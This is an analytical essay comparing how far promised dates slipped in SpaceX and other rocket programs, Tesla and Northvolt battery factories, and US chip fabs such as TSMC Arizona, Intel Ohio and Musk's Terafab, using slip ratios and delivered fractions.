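When New Space Economy predicted each of its eight flight-hardware milestones from the other seven, a very small sample, its typical error was about 17 months. Its list leaves out many smaller milestones, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, collected the dates under the author's direction. PitchBook (2026) counted more than new rockets and found that SpaceX had eventually delivered 66% of 51 commitments, 17% of them on time, with an average slip of 2.2 years. A somewhat shorter slip is expected with this broader count.

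### Revised dates

SpaceX's second and third dates have not been much more accurate than its first until very late in a project, even though its engineers know more by then. In March 2016, five years into the Falcon Heavy project, Shotwell expected the first flight that November. It came 15 months later than that, a slip ratio of 2.8. In December 2017 SpaceX planned to fly astronauts on Crew Dragon the following August, according to Fortune's *Last Night's Freaky California Rocket Launch Capped a Banner Year for SpaceX* (2017). The flight was 21 months late, a ratio of 3.8, which is worse than the ratio for the original 2014 promise.

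Launch dates became accurate only when the hardware was nearly ready to fly. Fortune also reported that the Falcon Heavy was due in January 2018, and it flew on 6 February. In December 2019 Musk said Crew Dragon would be physically ready in February and that safety reviews would take a few more months. It launched with astronauts on 30 May 2020.

In January 2020, SpaceNews quoted Musk comparing the development of new technology to Zeno's paradox, in which "at any given point, you're halfway there". If that were literally true, the best estimate of the time remaining would always be the time already spent. New Space Economy looked at three programs whose managers had repeatedly changed the launch date, and found that a typical revision added 14 months. The programs were the Falcon Heavy, NASA's SLS heavy rocket, and SpaceX's uncrewed Mars flights.

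### Musk's dates and official dates

New Space Economy also compared dates that Musk gave personally with dates from companies, NASA or regulators. Among vehicles that flew, the median slip ratio was 2.74 for Musk and 2.80 for the official dates. New Space Economy concluded that the optimism comes from the type of hardware and has little to do with who announces the date.

This finding rests on four milestones in each group, and it does not hold after the corrections above. With Dragon at 1.9 and Starship at 4.4, the official median falls to 2.6 and Musk's rises to about 3.4. The "official" group is also odd because it includes Falcon 1 and Falcon 9, whose dates came from a company Musk was already running. SpaceX agreed only two of the dates with an outside customer, NASA, and those two have the lowest ratios in the table, 1.9 and 2.0. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, but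 they are consistent with contract dates being more realistic than dates given in speeches.

### Starship's flight rate

Musk has also set yearly flight targets for Starship. In November 2021 he expected about a dozen launches in 2022, but there were none. The goal for 2025 was 25 flights, and SpaceX flew five, which New Market Pitch scores as a fivefold miss. The company flew 97% of its Falcon target that year.

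According to The Space Review, Starship's flight on 27 May 2025 was the third in a row to fail before it could attempt a controlled reentry, after SpaceX switched to a new version of the vehicle. Musk then forecast that the next three flights would come faster, about one every three or four weeks. At that rate, the third would have flown by late August 2025. It flew on 22 May 2026, 51 weeks after the forecast instead of 12. SpaceX had flown Starship four times in 2026 by mid-November.

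A yearly flight target for a rocket that does not yet work differs from the Falcon targets, because each flight is an experiment that may force a redesign. Such a target is a forecast of how quickly the engineers will solve problems they have not yet found.

### Mars

Earth and Mars line up well for a launch only about every 26 months, so missing a date usually delays a flight by at least two years. Musk has set at least four dates for an uncrewed flight to Mars.

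- **2018.** In April 2016 SpaceX said it would send a Dragon capsule, Red Dragon, to land on Mars as soon as 2018. It moved the flight to 2020 and then canceled it in 2017.
- **2022.** In September 2017 Musk said two cargo ships would land in 2022, a date he described at the time as aspirational.
- **2024.** In 2020 he thought SpaceX had a fighting chance of sending an uncrewed Starship in the 2024 window.
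- **2026.** In September 2024 he said SpaceX planned to send about five uncrewed Starships within two years. In early 2026 it put the Moon first, and the window is now passing without a launch.

He also said in 2016 that people could leave for Mars in 2024.

SpaceX dropped Red Dragon, which it had promised for 2018, in favor of a different vehicle, and it spent its effort on Starlink and a lunar lander for NASA. These promises therefore shouldn't be treated as one very late project, and scoring abandoned promises as overdue gives misleading results. New Space Economy puts the crewed landing at a ratio of at least 1.3 in June 2026, which is better than any vehicle in the table above, only because the promise was so long-range that the delay so far is small by comparison.

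New Space Economy separates "committed" hardware, backed by contracts or clear demand, from aspirations such as Mars. It finds that SpaceX delivered all eight committed projects and none of the five Mars ones. But those eight are the same finished milestones it used to measure delays, so they were bound to score 100%. A fairer list would include some paid projects that failed. In February 2017, SpaceX said two private customers had put down a significant deposit for a trip around the Moon in 2018. It then moved the trip to Starship, planned for 2023 with the Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa as the passenger. Maezawa canceled in June 2024. A paying customer probably makes delivery more likely, but the true delivery rate for such projects is below 100%.

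### Bezos, Beck and Boeing

Other companies' rockets have also been late, which suggests that Musk was not the main cause of SpaceX's delays. New Space Economy collected five of them and found a median slip ratio of 2.26 and a median slip of about 60 months. The ratio is lower than SpaceX's partly because these programs typically announced their dates about five years ahead, compared with 18 months for SpaceX. SpaceX's dates were proportionally more optimistic, but its customers usually had a shorter wait.

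Jeff Bezos announced New Glenn, a large rocket built by his company Blue Origin, in September 2016 and said it would fly before the end of the decade. It first flew on 16 January 2025. If the decade ended in December 2019, the flight was 60 months late and took 2.5 times as long as forecast, a ratio close to the middle of SpaceX's range. In February 2025 Blue Origin's chief executive expected the second flight in late spring, but it took place that November. The company was planning a return to flight again in June 2026, according to headlines in Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026).

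Boeing provides the closest comparison, because NASA hired it and SpaceX on the same day in September 2014 to do the same job by the same year. Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024, about 83 months late, while SpaceX's Crew Dragon was about 35 months late. Starliner took 3.5 times as long as planned, and Crew Dragon took 2.0 times as long. Boeing had no celebrity founder making predictions, and it had much more experience building spacecraft.

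Rocket Lab, founded by Peter Beck, forecasts both launch dates for new rockets and yearly launch counts, as SpaceX does. In March 2021 Beck said that Neutron, a new medium-sized rocket, would launch in 2024. In November 2025 the company moved the date into 2026, which puts the slip ratio above 1.2 even if he meant the last day of 2024. Rocket Lab planned 22 launches in 2024 of its small rocket, Electron, which has been in service for years, and made 16. For 2025 it forecast more than 20 and made 21.

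## Battery factories

Building a battery factory is easier than developing a new rocket but harder than launching another Falcon 9. Several companies already make billions of lithium-ion cells, but a company new to the business has to learn a long series of delicate steps, and it may scrap much of what it makes until it does. The share of cells good enough to sell is called the *yield*. Low yield is also a problem for chip plants.

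Companies measure a battery factory's output in gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, the total energy that a year's worth of its cells can store. One GWh is enough for about 14,000 cars with 70-kilowatt-hour (kWh) batteries. Announcements usually give *capacity*, which is what the machines could make if everything ran well. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate".

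### Tesla and Panasonic in Nevada

In February 2014 Tesla published plans for a "Gigafactory" that would make 35 GWh of cells and 50 GWh of battery packs a year by 2020, the year it expected to build about 500,000 cars. Panasonic, which already made Tesla's cells, agreed that July to run the cell lines. Their joint announcement, quoted by Green Car Reports, gave the same targets. Tesla's *Continuing Our Investment in Nevada* says the planned output exceeded what the world had made in 2013.

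Many people doubted Tesla's plan for its Gigafactory. Lux Research, a consultancy, expected Tesla to sell about 240,000 cars in 2020 and have up to 57% too much battery capacity, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Nevada gets Tesla's Gigafactory after all while analysts voice overcapacity concerns*.

| Date | Cell production rate in Nevada (GWh a year) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
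| 2018 | 20 | jessfraz, in *Battery Day* |
| April 2019 | about 24 | a post by Musk |
| September 2020 | about 35 | E&E News |
| Early 2023 | over 37 | Tesla |

Panasonic therefore reached the promised rate at about the promised time, but it probably made less than 35 GWh over the whole of 2020. By early 2023 the plant had made 7.3 billion cells in six years. At roughly 17 watt-hours each, that is about 125 GWh, or an average of 21 GWh a year. Tesla missed the pack target by more. Its 1.5 million packs and 14 GWh of storage modules total about 120 GWh over the same six years, so it could not have made 50 GWh in 2020.

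Tesla delivered 499,550 cars in 2020, almost exactly the 500,000 in its 2014 plan, though some came from a new factory in Shanghai that used other suppliers' cells. In 2016 it had moved the target date up to 2018, but it built only about 255,000 cars that year.

### Battery Day

At its Battery Day event on 22 September 2020, Tesla said it would start making its own cells. The new cell, the *4680*, is 46 mm wide and 80 mm tall and holds about five times as much energy as the Nevada cell. Musk and his battery chief, Drew Baglino, made four promises that can be checked.

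- **Output.** Tesla would make 100 GWh of its own cells in 2022 and 3,000 GWh a year by 2030, Greentech Media reported.
- **Pilot line.** A 10 GWh line in Fremont, California, would take about a year to reach full capacity.
- **Cost.** Cells would cost 56% less per kWh, with the full benefit arriving in about three years. Tesla attributed 14 points of this to the cell's design, 18 to the factory, 17 to new electrode materials and 7 to building the cells into the car's structure.
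- **A cheap car.** In about three years Tesla would be able to make a $25,000 electric car that was also fully autonomous.

In its best reported week of 2022, Tesla made 868,000 of the cells, a rate of less than 4 GWh a year, so the delivered fraction for the 100 GWh promise was under 0.04. The pilot line was running at well under half its intended rate a year after it was due to reach full output. Production reached nearly 1.4 million cells a week in March 2024, or about 7 GWh a year, and Tesla made its 100 millionth cell by that September, according to BASENOR's *Tesla's Giga Texas Cathode Plant Goes Live* (2026). BASENOR sells Tesla accessories, but its figures fit what Tesla's managers told investors in 2024. One hundred million cells hold about 9 GWh, so in four years Tesla had made less than a tenth of what it had promised for 2022.

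Installed capacity has since grown a lot. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists 40 GWh for the 4680 in Texas, and the next quarter's report lists slightly more. Even if Tesla produced at full capacity, it would be at 40% of its 2022 target four years after the deadline. The slip ratio is already above 2.7.

Actual output must be lower. In the second quarter of 2026 Tesla built 8,822 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y. If all of them were Cybertrucks, which have 123 kWh packs, they used cells at a rate of about 4 GWh a year. Electrek reported that Tesla has also resumed putting 4680 cells in some Model Ys, mainly because of tariffs. If Tesla used them in all 250,000 Model Ys that its Texas factory can build in a year, the total would be about 23 GWh a year. Tesla does not say how many Model Ys have 4680 cells.

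The 2030 target of 3,000 GWh a year looks out of reach. It is about six times what CATL, the world's largest battery maker, produced in 2024. Tesla has 40 GWh of 4680 capacity and a 7 GWh line in Nevada that is just starting up. It plans to begin making cells at Grünheide, near Berlin, in 2027 and to reach up to 18 GWh a year there, according to Battery-News' *Battery Cells "Made in Grünheide"* (2026). This existing and planned capacity totals 65 GWh, about 2% of the target. In November 2020 Musk said the Berlin site might reach 250 GWh. In January 2023 Tesla announced a 100 GWh factory for 4680 cells in Nevada without giving a date, and its 2026 reports list no 4680 capacity there.

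Tesla doesn't publish its cost per kWh, so outsiders can't properly check whether it kept its promise to halve that cost. BASENOR repeats Tesla's statement that the 4680 had become its cheapest cell per kWh by the end of 2024. That is progress, but it doesn't show that the cost halved. In BloombergNEF's annual surveys, the average price of a battery pack fell 16%, from $137 per kWh in 2020 to $115 in 2024. In December 2025 L&F, a South Korean supplier, cut the value of its contract to supply material for the 4680 from $2.9 billion to about $7,400, which suggests that Tesla needed far less material than planned.

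Musk forecast that Tesla could make a $25,000 car by September 2023. The promise counts as abandoned because Reuters reported in April 2024 that Tesla had canceled the car, and in October 2024 Musk called a regular car at that price pointless. Tesla is now building the Cybercab and sells cheaper versions of the Model 3 and Model Y, but those cost well over $25,000.

### Dry electrode coating

Every lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, a negative *anode* (mostly graphite) and a positive *cathode* (a metal oxide). Each is a thin layer of powder on metal foil. Factories usually mix the powder with a liquid solvent to make a slurry, spread it on the foil, dry it in very large ovens and recover the solvent. The Information described Tesla's plan to skip the liquid and press dry powder straight onto the foil. This would reduce the space and energy needed for this step to a tenth and cut the battery's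 cost by about 10%. Tesla had acquired the technology in 2019 when it bought Maxwell Technologies for about $235 million.

Tesla got the anode to work fairly early, but not the cathode. *How Tesla's Fully Dry 4680 Battery Finally Delivers on Eight Years*, an article on a battery trade site, lists the problems as cracking, coatings that peeled off the foil, scrap, and unreliable machines. Cathode powder is harder and more abrasive than the graphite in the anode. Without a liquid to spread the powder evenly, rollers have to press it into a film with great force, which wears them out and can leave the film uneven. At factory speed, a small defect ruins a long stretch of electrode. Press reports in 2024 said Tesla was losing 70% to 80% of its dry cathode in test production, compared with less than 2% on a conventional line.

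For several years Tesla made cells with a dry anode and a conventional cathode, so it missed out on much of the expected saving. It did not confirm that it was using the dry process for both electrodes in Austin until January 2026, more than five years after Battery Day.

Musk had acknowledged on Battery Day that the process did not yet have a high yield, so it was a mistake to forecast a date and a volume for it. The volume was plausible, since CATL added about 220 GWh of capacity in 2022 alone, using methods it already knew. But Tesla needed an unproven process to work and output per line to rise roughly sixfold, both within about two years. It expected a single assembly line to make 20 GWh a year, while Panasonic was using at least 11 lines to make 35 GWh in Nevada.

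### Northvolt

Peter Carlsson ran Tesla's supply chain before he co-founded Northvolt, a Swedish battery company, in 2016. In 2017 he announced a factory in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, that would start production in late 2020 and make 32 GWh of batteries a year by 2023. Northvolt later increased the plan to 60 GWh and announced more factories in Sweden, Germany and Canada. It raised about $15 billion and won orders worth more than $50 billion from Volkswagen, BMW, Volvo and others.

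Northvolt produced its first cell in December 2021, about a year late. In 2023 it made less than 1% of the 16 GWh its installed machines could in theory produce, so the delivered fraction for the 32 GWh promise was below 0.005. This is the worst result for any plant in this section that opened.

Northvolt made its cells with the ordinary wet process, which Asian companies had run for decades, but the work was new to Northvolt and most of its staff. The company was also trying to make its own cathode material, recycle old batteries and plan several other factories. Robert Meyer, who leads Tesla's cell factory at Grünheide, told Battery-News that Tesla does not require applicants to have made cells before. Like Tesla, Northvolt was short of experienced workers, but it had no sister factory to learn from.

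In mid-2024 BMW canceled a €2 billion order with Northvolt. That September Northvolt halted the expansion at Skellefteå and cut 1,600 jobs. In November it filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States with about $30 million in cash and $5.8 billion in debt, and Carlsson resigned the next day. Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025, and Lyten, an American start-up, agreed that August to buy most of what was left.

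Northvolt ran out of money because its production process failed. The company acknowledged its production problems but also blamed expensive capital and weaker demand. Both of these pressures were real, and sales of battery-electric cars in the EU fell about 6% in 2024. But BMW still wanted cells and reportedly turned to Samsung SDI, a Korean manufacturer. If Northvolt had been producing 16 GWh a year, it would have had revenue and a much better case for a rescue.

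### Plants that opened on time

In December 2021, Toyota chose a site in North Carolina for a battery plant that it planned to open in 2025. It started production in November 2025, so the slip ratio is about 1, though the plant will take years to reach its full 30 GWh. When Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019, Musk aimed to start making the Model 3 there by the end of the year, and the first cars came out that December. Tesla already built the same car in California, so Shanghai was much closer to a repeat build than the 4680 battery was.

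In July 2018 CATL announced its first European plant, in the German state of Thuringia, with production to start in 2021. It made its first cells there in December 2022. If the deadline was the end of 2021, the slip ratio is about 1.3, lower than for any of the new SpaceX vehicles above. SVOLT, another Chinese battery maker, said in 2021 that it would have 600 GWh of capacity by 2025. It fell far short, and in 2024 it gave up its two planned German plants.

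A battery plant can open on time and still fail, so its opening date alone can make a forecast look more accurate than it was. In September 2021, Ford and the Korean company SK On announced 129 GWh of capacity at three plants in Kentucky and Tennessee, to start in 2025. The first Kentucky plant began production on schedule in August 2025. By December, Ford had decided to stop making car batteries there and convert the site to storage batteries, because it was selling far fewer large electric vehicles than it had planned.

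| Promise | Due | What arrived | Main cause of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panasonic and Tesla, Nevada: 35 GWh of cells a year | 2020 | A rate of about 35 GWh in 2020 | Little or none |
| Tesla: 100 GWh of its own cells | 2022 | A rate under 4 GWh in its best week | Process |
| Northvolt: 32 GWh in Skellefteå | 2023 | Under 0.16 GWh | Process, then finance |
| Britishvolt: first cells in northern England | end 2023 | Nothing; collapsed in January 2023 | Finance |
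| CATL: first cells in Germany | 2021 | December 2022 | Slower start-up |
| Ford and SK On: first cells in Kentucky | 2025 | August 2025, then conversion | Demand |
| Toyota: first cells in North Carolina | 2025 | November 2025 | None |

Britishvolt, a start-up without a big customer, ran out of money before it had built its plant, so production problems could not have caused its failure.

### How much of the announced capacity exists

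In 2021 Transport & Environment, a Brussels research and campaign group, added up the battery factories that companies had planned for Europe and got about 460 GWh of capacity by 2025. The largest plants running in 2025 belonged to LG in Poland, Samsung SDI and SK On in Hungary, CATL in Germany, and the carmakers' venture ACC in France. Their stated capacities total around 200 GWh, a little under half of what was planned. Companies built an even smaller share of the newly announced capacity, because the 200 GWh includes large plants that LG and Samsung were already running in 2021.

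Transport & Environment also judged in 2023 that 68% of the battery capacity planned for Europe by 2030 was at risk of delay, reduction or cancellation, and in 2024 it still put the share above half. The group campaigns for stronger support for European battery makers, so it has some reason to emphasize the risk, and a project at risk may still go ahead. Bloomberg counted 11 of 16 planned factories led by European companies that had been delayed or canceled by late 2024. In October 2026, Battery-News was still describing projects across Europe as delayed, scaled back or halted.

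American plans have gone better. The International Energy Agency calculated that US capacity had doubled since 2022 to more than 200 GWh in 2024, with nearly 700 GWh more under construction. Korean companies, which had made cells at scale for years, ran or had a share in about 40% of the existing capacity. In early 2023 the US Department of Energy had projected nearly 1,000 GWh for North America by 2030, and finishing the US plants under construction would achieve most of that. But the Kentucky plant was part of the same boom, and weak demand changed its purpose within four months of opening.

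None of these counts tracks every announced factory to its outcome, and all of them measure capacity, not production. Northvolt would have been listed at 16 GWh in 2023, although it made almost nothing that year.

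## Chip factories

A chip factory (*fab*), like a battery plant, can be finished and still produce almost nothing that anyone will buy. Fabs turn *wafers*, silicon discs 30 centimeters across, into chips by repeating a few kinds of step many times. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process, or *node*, with a number such as 3 nm or 2 nm. A smaller number means a newer process, but the numbers no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

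Northvolt failed because it couldn't make good battery cells. Most companies in this section have made chips for decades, and their longest delays had a different cause.

### From announcement to useful output

A company needs a site and permits before it can build a chip factory (fab). *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists site requirements including ground that doesn't shake, about five million gallons of water a day, and as much electricity as 50,000 homes use. Air-quality permits for some large US projects took 12 to 18 months. Full federal environmental reviews averaged 4.5 years, and VerWey warned that taking federal subsidies could trigger one. In October 2024 Congress exempted subsidized fabs whose construction began by the end of that year, a deadline Micron's New York project missed.

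The next step is the *shell*, the building that will house the machines. A shortage of builders can delay it. A company with doubts can also build it slowly, or finish it and wait for customers before spending the rest, since the shell accounts for only 20% to 40% of a new fab's capital cost. A finished shell is therefore weak evidence that the fab will make chips soon.

Equipping the shell of a chip factory takes 9 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware. A single extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns, fills 40 freight containers. Few people know how to install these machines, and a factory far from the industry's main centers may have to fly installers in.

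Then the company has to *qualify* the line by showing that it makes chips to specification, and customers test their own designs on it. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* puts qualification and the first increase in output at up to a year, and longer for the most advanced chips, which take more than 1,000 steps to make. The last stage is raising the yield, the share of chips that work. This is much easier when the company copies a process that already works elsewhere, and a new process can stall at this stage for years.

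### How long fabs normally take

VerWey's figures are the best public base rate for how long fabs take to go from the start of construction to the start of production. They cover about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

| Region | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
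| Southeast Asia | 781 |
| World | 682 |

The United States has become slower at building chip factories (fabs). Its average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when China averaged 675 days and Taiwan 642. The 918-day average covers only 22 fabs, so one or two very slow projects could have raised it. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the largest fabs, all in Asia, averaged 655 to 731 days depending on the region.

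These averages are too low to judge announcements by, because they leave out the months before construction. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, puts the time from permits and design to the first wafers at about 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and 20 in Taiwan. According to TechSpot, Exyte's main explanation is that Taiwanese builders have more practice. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* adds that American permits are slow and that American crews don't build around the clock.

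VerWey also counted only fabs that had started production by December 2020, so long-overdue projects are missing from the averages.

### TSMC in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona that would start production in 2024 and make up to 20,000 wafers a month. Construction began in April 2021. In July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the company couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and Fortune (2023) reported that production would probably slip to 2025. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, recorded a one-year delay.

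But TSMC later announced that the fab was in volume production by late 2024, so the original forecast was right and the revised one was too pessimistic. TSMC met its original date because it had allowed plenty of time. The fab took roughly 1,300 days to build and start up, about 40% longer than the US average for the 2010s. According to the City of Phoenix, the fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, where TSMC was already running the same process.

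The fab's output is uncertain. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) cites Apple's figure of more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. If each were as big as an iPhone processor, Apple's chips alone would take about 15,000 wafers a month, three-quarters of the promised capacity, but many of them may be much smaller.

The second fab is late. TSMC (2022) said in December 2022 that the fab would start making 3 nm chips in 2026. Just over a year later, Liu told investors to expect 2027 or 2028. In remarks quoted by Wccftech, he said the choice of technology for the half-built shell depended on US incentives and customers' demand. In January 2026 TSMC moved the date up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to hurry, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. By October it was installing equipment and aiming for the third quarter of 2027,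 according to an account of its earnings call (张, 2026). If TSMC meets that date, the slip ratio will be about 1.2.

TSMC has scheduled a third fab for the end of the decade, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the fab's equipment would start to arrive in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date. At the ceremony, President Trump put the total investment at $365 billion, and TSMC had to clarify that it was still $265 billion.

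### Samsung, Intel and Micron

In November 2021 Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, for a $17 billion fab that it planned to open in the second half of 2024. It built most of the shell, then delayed the rest because it had no big customers, according to SamMobile (2026). In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Taylor, which revived the project. In February 2026 local officials cleared 88,000 square feet for use, and SemiMedia (2026) reported that Samsung planned volume production in the second half of the year. In March, TrendForce's *Delay at Samsung's Taylor Reportedly Slips Mass Production to 2027* (2026) cited a Korean newspaper's report that full production would not start until early 2027.

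In July 2026, Electrek's *Samsung's Texas fab enters production for Tesla's AI5 chip on 2nm* reported that Samsung was only preparing to start production, despite the headline. A start in early 2027 would give a slip ratio of about 1.7. Samsung has also changed its plan for the Taylor fab from a 4 nm process to the newer 2 nm one.

Intel announced two fabs near Columbus, Ohio, in January 2022, with production to start in 2025. In early 2024 it moved the date to late 2026, citing a weak market and slow government grants, according to Sumability's *Intel Pushes Back $20 Billion Ohio Chip Plant Timeline to Late 2026*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A year later it moved the first fab to 2030 or 2031 and the second to 2032, according to Axios' *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030* (2025). Intel said in its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) that construction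 had never stopped. In August 2026 it still aimed to complete the first fab by 2031 but wouldn't disclose how much it had built, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026).

In October 2022, the memory-chip maker Micron announced plans for up to four fabs near Syracuse, New York, costing as much as $100 billion over more than 20 years. It planned to begin construction in 2024 and increase output in "the latter half of the decade". It broke ground on 16 January 2026, after years of delays, according to TrendForce's *Micron to Break Ground on U.S.'s Largest Chip Plant in New York* (2026). The site's environmental review lasted until late 2025, and Micron had meanwhile decided to build a second new fab in Idaho first. Micron's May 2026 slides (Micron, 2026) show the first New York wafer in 2030. The company has since started putting up the building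 ahead of its revised schedule, according to w.media's *Micron begins vertical construction at Clay fab ahead of schedule*.

Tom's Hardware describes Micron's first New York fab as about five years late, which assumes an original date of 2025. Micron's wording was "the latter half of the decade", which could also mean as late as the end of 2029. In that case, the fab will be at most a year late. The slip ratio is 2.5 with the earlier date and 1.1 with the later one, which the table uses.

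| Fab | Announced | Promised | Actual or current date | Slip ratio | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | May 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024 | 1.0 | None in the end |
| TSMC Arizona, second | Dec 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 1.2 | Demand and subsidies |
| Samsung Taylor | Nov 2021 | Late 2024 | Early 2027 | 1.7 | No customers |
| Intel Ohio, first | Jan 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | 2.3 to 2.5 | Demand |
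| Micron New York, first | Oct 2022 | By end of 2029 | 2030 | 1.1 | Permits, Idaho first |

Four of the five ratios rest on the companies' current schedules and could still change.

### Demand, subsidies or engineering

The only clear on-site problem was a shortage of installers at TSMC's first fab, and TSMC made up the lost time. The delays of two years or more began when companies didn't expect enough customers.

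Late subsidies seem to have mattered less than the companies suggested. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, but most of the big awards became final only at the end of 2024. Intel had blamed slow grants for its first delay. In November 2024 it secured up to $7.86 billion for Ohio and other sites, but three months later it postponed the Ohio site by about four more years. This time it said it needed to match production to "the needs of our business and broader market demand", as quoted by ENR. TrendForce attributed Samsung's delay to missing subsidies, but Samsung got its final award in December 2024 and still waited for Tesla's order before going ahead. TSMC kept the 2028 date for its second fab after the award and moved it earlier only when customers pushed.

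Demand for advanced chips was far higher in 2024 than in 2021, so "weak demand" is a slightly misleading description of what happened. Buyers were spending on AI servers, which ran mostly on Nvidia and AMD processors made by TSMC, not on Intel's. Samsung and Intel lacked customers partly because TSMC's processes were better, and poor engineering can leave a fab empty years later.

### Five nodes in four years

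Pat Gelsinger became Intel's chief executive in February 2021, after years of delays to its 10 nm and 7 nm processes. That July he promised that Intel would retake the lead in process technology by 2025, under a plan the company summed up as "five nodes in four years".

| Node | Plan in July 2021 | First product on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 2021 | November 2021 |
| Intel 4 | Ready in late 2022, products in 2023 | December 2023 |
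| Intel 3 | Ready in late 2023 | June 2024 |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | None; dropped in September 2024 |
| Intel 18A | Early 2025 | January 2026 |

Intel usually counted a node as delivered when it was "manufacturing ready", meaning that a fab could start making products with it. By that measure, Intel had delivered four of the five nodes by July 2025, four years into the plan, but only three were in products on sale. When Intel dropped 20A, it moved the engineers to 18A and still called the plan on track, because 18A used the new transistor and power wiring developed for 20A.

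Intel's count of five nodes in four years was generous, because Intel 7 was a new name for an improved 10 nm process that was almost ready for sale, and Intel 3 was a refinement of Intel 4. Intel also moved the 18A date forward to the second half of 2024 and then missed it. Still, 18A was a new process. Intel promised it within 48 months, and chips made with it reached stores after 54, a slip ratio of 1.1. That is a smaller slip than for any new SpaceX vehicle, and far smaller than for Intel's Ohio factory.

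The promise did not cover yield or customers. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief said 18A yields were high enough to supply products but not yet high enough for normal profits. Gelsinger had hoped the new nodes would win outside customers, but few had placed large orders when he left in December 2024. Intel had even planned to make the main silicon for one of its own processor families on 20A, but was buying it from TSMC instead. Intel's Ohio site would have little work until outside customers came.

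### Terafab

On 21 March 2026 Musk presented Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX to make their own chips for cars, robots and AI. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," he said. He gave no timeline, according to Nation Thailand's *Musk launches Terafab to build chips for cars, robots and space AI*, but he did give an amount. Outlook Business' *What Is Terafab?* describes a $25 billion plant in Austin that would use a 2 nm process and produce a terawatt of computing power a year.

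A terawatt would take a billion chips drawing 1,000 watts each. If each chip uses two of the largest pieces of silicon that a lithography machine can print, as Nvidia's B200 does, one wafer holds about 30 chips. Terafab would need some 33 million wafers a year, even if every chip worked. This is about 140 times the planned capacity of TSMC's first Arizona fab, and about twice what TSMC could make in 2024 across all its factories and processes.

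By August the site had moved to Grimes County, northwest of Houston. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) described a $16.8 billion plant of 100 million square feet, five times the size of the world's largest building. WOAI's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) reported the groundbreaking on 13 August. The budget looks far too small for the building. TSMC planned to spend $12 billion, at 2020 prices, on capacity for 20,000 wafers a month. If Musk's $16.8 billion covers only the shell, VerWey's cost shares imply a total of $42 billion to $84 billion.

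Dates have appeared since, but they are vague and come from weak sources. *Elon Musk Terafab Construction Plan advances with 100 million square feet* (Shaw, 2026) mentions production goals for 2027 and unanswered questions about funding. In October, *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gave a 2027 target for test chips, a 2028 timeline and an expansion that could cost $119 billion. A small pilot line could make test chips in 2027, but volume production in 2028 would be faster than usual. A fab that broke ground in August 2026 would start production in February 2029 at the average American speed of the 2010s, or in early 2030 at the speed of TSMC's first Arizona fab. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run an advanced fab before.

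Terafab would look more credible with an experienced operator. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but insisted that TSMC run any such factory, 张 reported. If TSMC ran it, Terafab might be closer to a repeat build, though no longer quite the project Musk announced.

### What limited AI chips from 2024 to 2026

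Delays at American fabs did very little to limit the supply of AI chips in these years. Of the five fabs in the table, only TSMC's first in Arizona was making chips by December 2026, and it opened on time. Its first chips for Nvidia and others still had to go to Taiwan for assembly, according to TrendForce.

An AI processor needs *advanced packaging*, which places the processor silicon beside stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* and connects them with very fine wiring. TSMC's main method is called CoWoS. In 2024, packaging and memory were the parts of the supply chain in shortest supply. Processor silicon was less of a constraint, because at 30 chips a wafer, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month could supply up to 7 million B200-sized processors a year. SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said in May 2024 that it had sold all of that year's output and nearly all of the next year's.

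TSMC has added packaging lines much faster than anyone can build a fab in Ohio. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said packaging capacity had probably quadrupled in less than two years. Packaging was still in short supply in July 2026, when *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) described a small city whose sugarcane fields were becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

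By 2026 wafers had become scarce too. Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, describes an unprecedented expansion of wafer and packaging capacity, and 张 reported that TSMC had nearly 25 projects under way, most of them in Taiwan. The projects include an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026), customers had reportedly booked all the output of four American fabs by March, though only one was running.

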